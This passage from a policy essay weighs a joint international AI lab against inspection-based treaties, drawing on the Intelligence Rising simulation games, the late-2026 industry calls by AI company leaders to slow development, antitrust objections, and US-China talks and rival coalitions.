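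| Are partners sharing their best ideas? | They don't need to know | Very hard to tell |
| How much could a hidden project achieve? | It would have to develop new methods itself | It could use the joint lab's methods, so it would need less compute |

The main advantage of a joint project is that its members would see the work every day and wouldn't have to guess what a rival was doing in secret. The planners of the Atomic Development Authority preferred ownership to inspection partly for this reason. But a partner's scientist inside the joint lab would learn far more about how to build AI than a treaty inspector needs to know to count chips. A joint project would therefore improve verification but make a breakout more dangerous.

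Either arrangement would need evaluators that both governments trusted. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks has questioned the independence of the evaluator METR. If someone so close to the White House doubts METR, Beijing could hardly accept it as a neutral inspector. A joint lab could avoid some of this problem by letting each country send its own people.

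### What happens in simulated races

Some evidence about cooperation comes from a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, which usually has 8 to 12 players. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, a team can take two actions that it invents and must decide what AI research to do. It can keep its actions or research secret. Teams also build up money, as well as military, cyber and diplomatic power. A facilitator decides what happens. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll usually helps determine whether it is safe.

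*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Only a few produced an agreement to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly, and cheating was common in those. After the teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could ask each one in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one important team would not.

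Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Facilitators nearly always gave the winning team a chance to delay deployment over safety concerns. No team took it, even though many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to do so.

Teams often waited until the last turns to negotiate, and then usually failed to find terms that satisfied both governments. When they did sign a hurried agreement, cheating often led to cyberattacks or military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best results came from recognising the problem early, building trust over several years and agreeing on thorough verification. Even then, a dice roll could produce a disaster.

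These games are more useful for identifying how cooperation might fail than for estimating how often it would. The three facilitators helped to design the game, judged the players' moves and then drew the lessons from their own experience. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they don't give an exact number of agreements. The game also has a final turn, after which nobody can punish a cheat, whereas in Stafford and Trager's model the threat of later punishment holds a deal together. A real race might also have a final turn, if the first country to build superintelligence could ignore everyone else, but governments can't know when that turn will come.

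### The position in late 2026

Company leaders acted first, when the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on September 12 (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei prompted these endorsements with an essay that proposes three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to coordinate with China. He doesn't insist on that order.

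Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators. Musk suggested that rivals review each other's models before release, and Hassabis had already proposed a standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. All these ideas would keep the companies separate. The employees were even more cautious in their statement. As Mowshowitz points out, they asked governments to prepare the means of slowing down but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

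It isn't clear that American companies could legally coordinate even their pace. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that antitrust enforcers might object. Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an exemption that would let them form "a cartel". He thinks product liability and market pressure are enough to discipline them. If agreeing on a pace raises this objection, a full merger of the leading labs would probably need explicit government support.

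The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommends outside checks similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators across the industry. Amodei wants legislation to go further and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

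His proposals for China show how far even supporters of pacing are from backing a joint project. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and strengthening protection against the theft and copying of American models. A joint US-China lab would have to give China access to much of what these measures are meant to withhold.

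China's foreign ministry responded to the essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). But Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because both increasingly need it.

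The talks and incident hotline that the two governments agreed to that autumn were small steps in that direction. Sacks had said in May that talks were worthwhile but would have limited results because each country still has to protect itself from the other, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more bluntly in September that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", Axios reported.

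Existing methods can't rule out a small secret project, so the common objection that nobody could verify China's compliance with a deal is partly right. But a deal doesn't always require perfect verification. In Stafford and Trager's model, some bargains survive even when one side can't see what the other is doing. A hotline is also a modest test of trust, since each government can compare the other's reports with its own intelligence.

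Meanwhile, each country is building its own group of partners. In July, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the China-backed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which will work on rules and technical standards. The American initiative, Pax Silica, covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips. Financial Express cites an August report that Washington was preparing to tell dozens of countries they couldn't belong to both, though Kazakhstan had already joined both.

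Neither group is a joint project, but Pax Silica could make it easier to start one without China. Its members include Japan, South Korea and Australia, which are also on MacAskill's list of founders. A coalition built on it would include much of the chip supply chain but not China, whose exclusion worries both MacAskill and supporters of a US-China lab.

No government appears to have proposed building frontier AI jointly with its main rival. The US-China dialogue is about managing risks, and the European Commission's "CERN for AI" is a programme of data centres. MacAskill only tentatively favours an international project, but he is more confident that people should work out the details now, in case some event suddenly changes what governments will accept. The failed last-minute negotiations in Intelligence Rising are a good reason to do this, since governments that waited for a crisis would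 have to settle control, compute and verification all at once.
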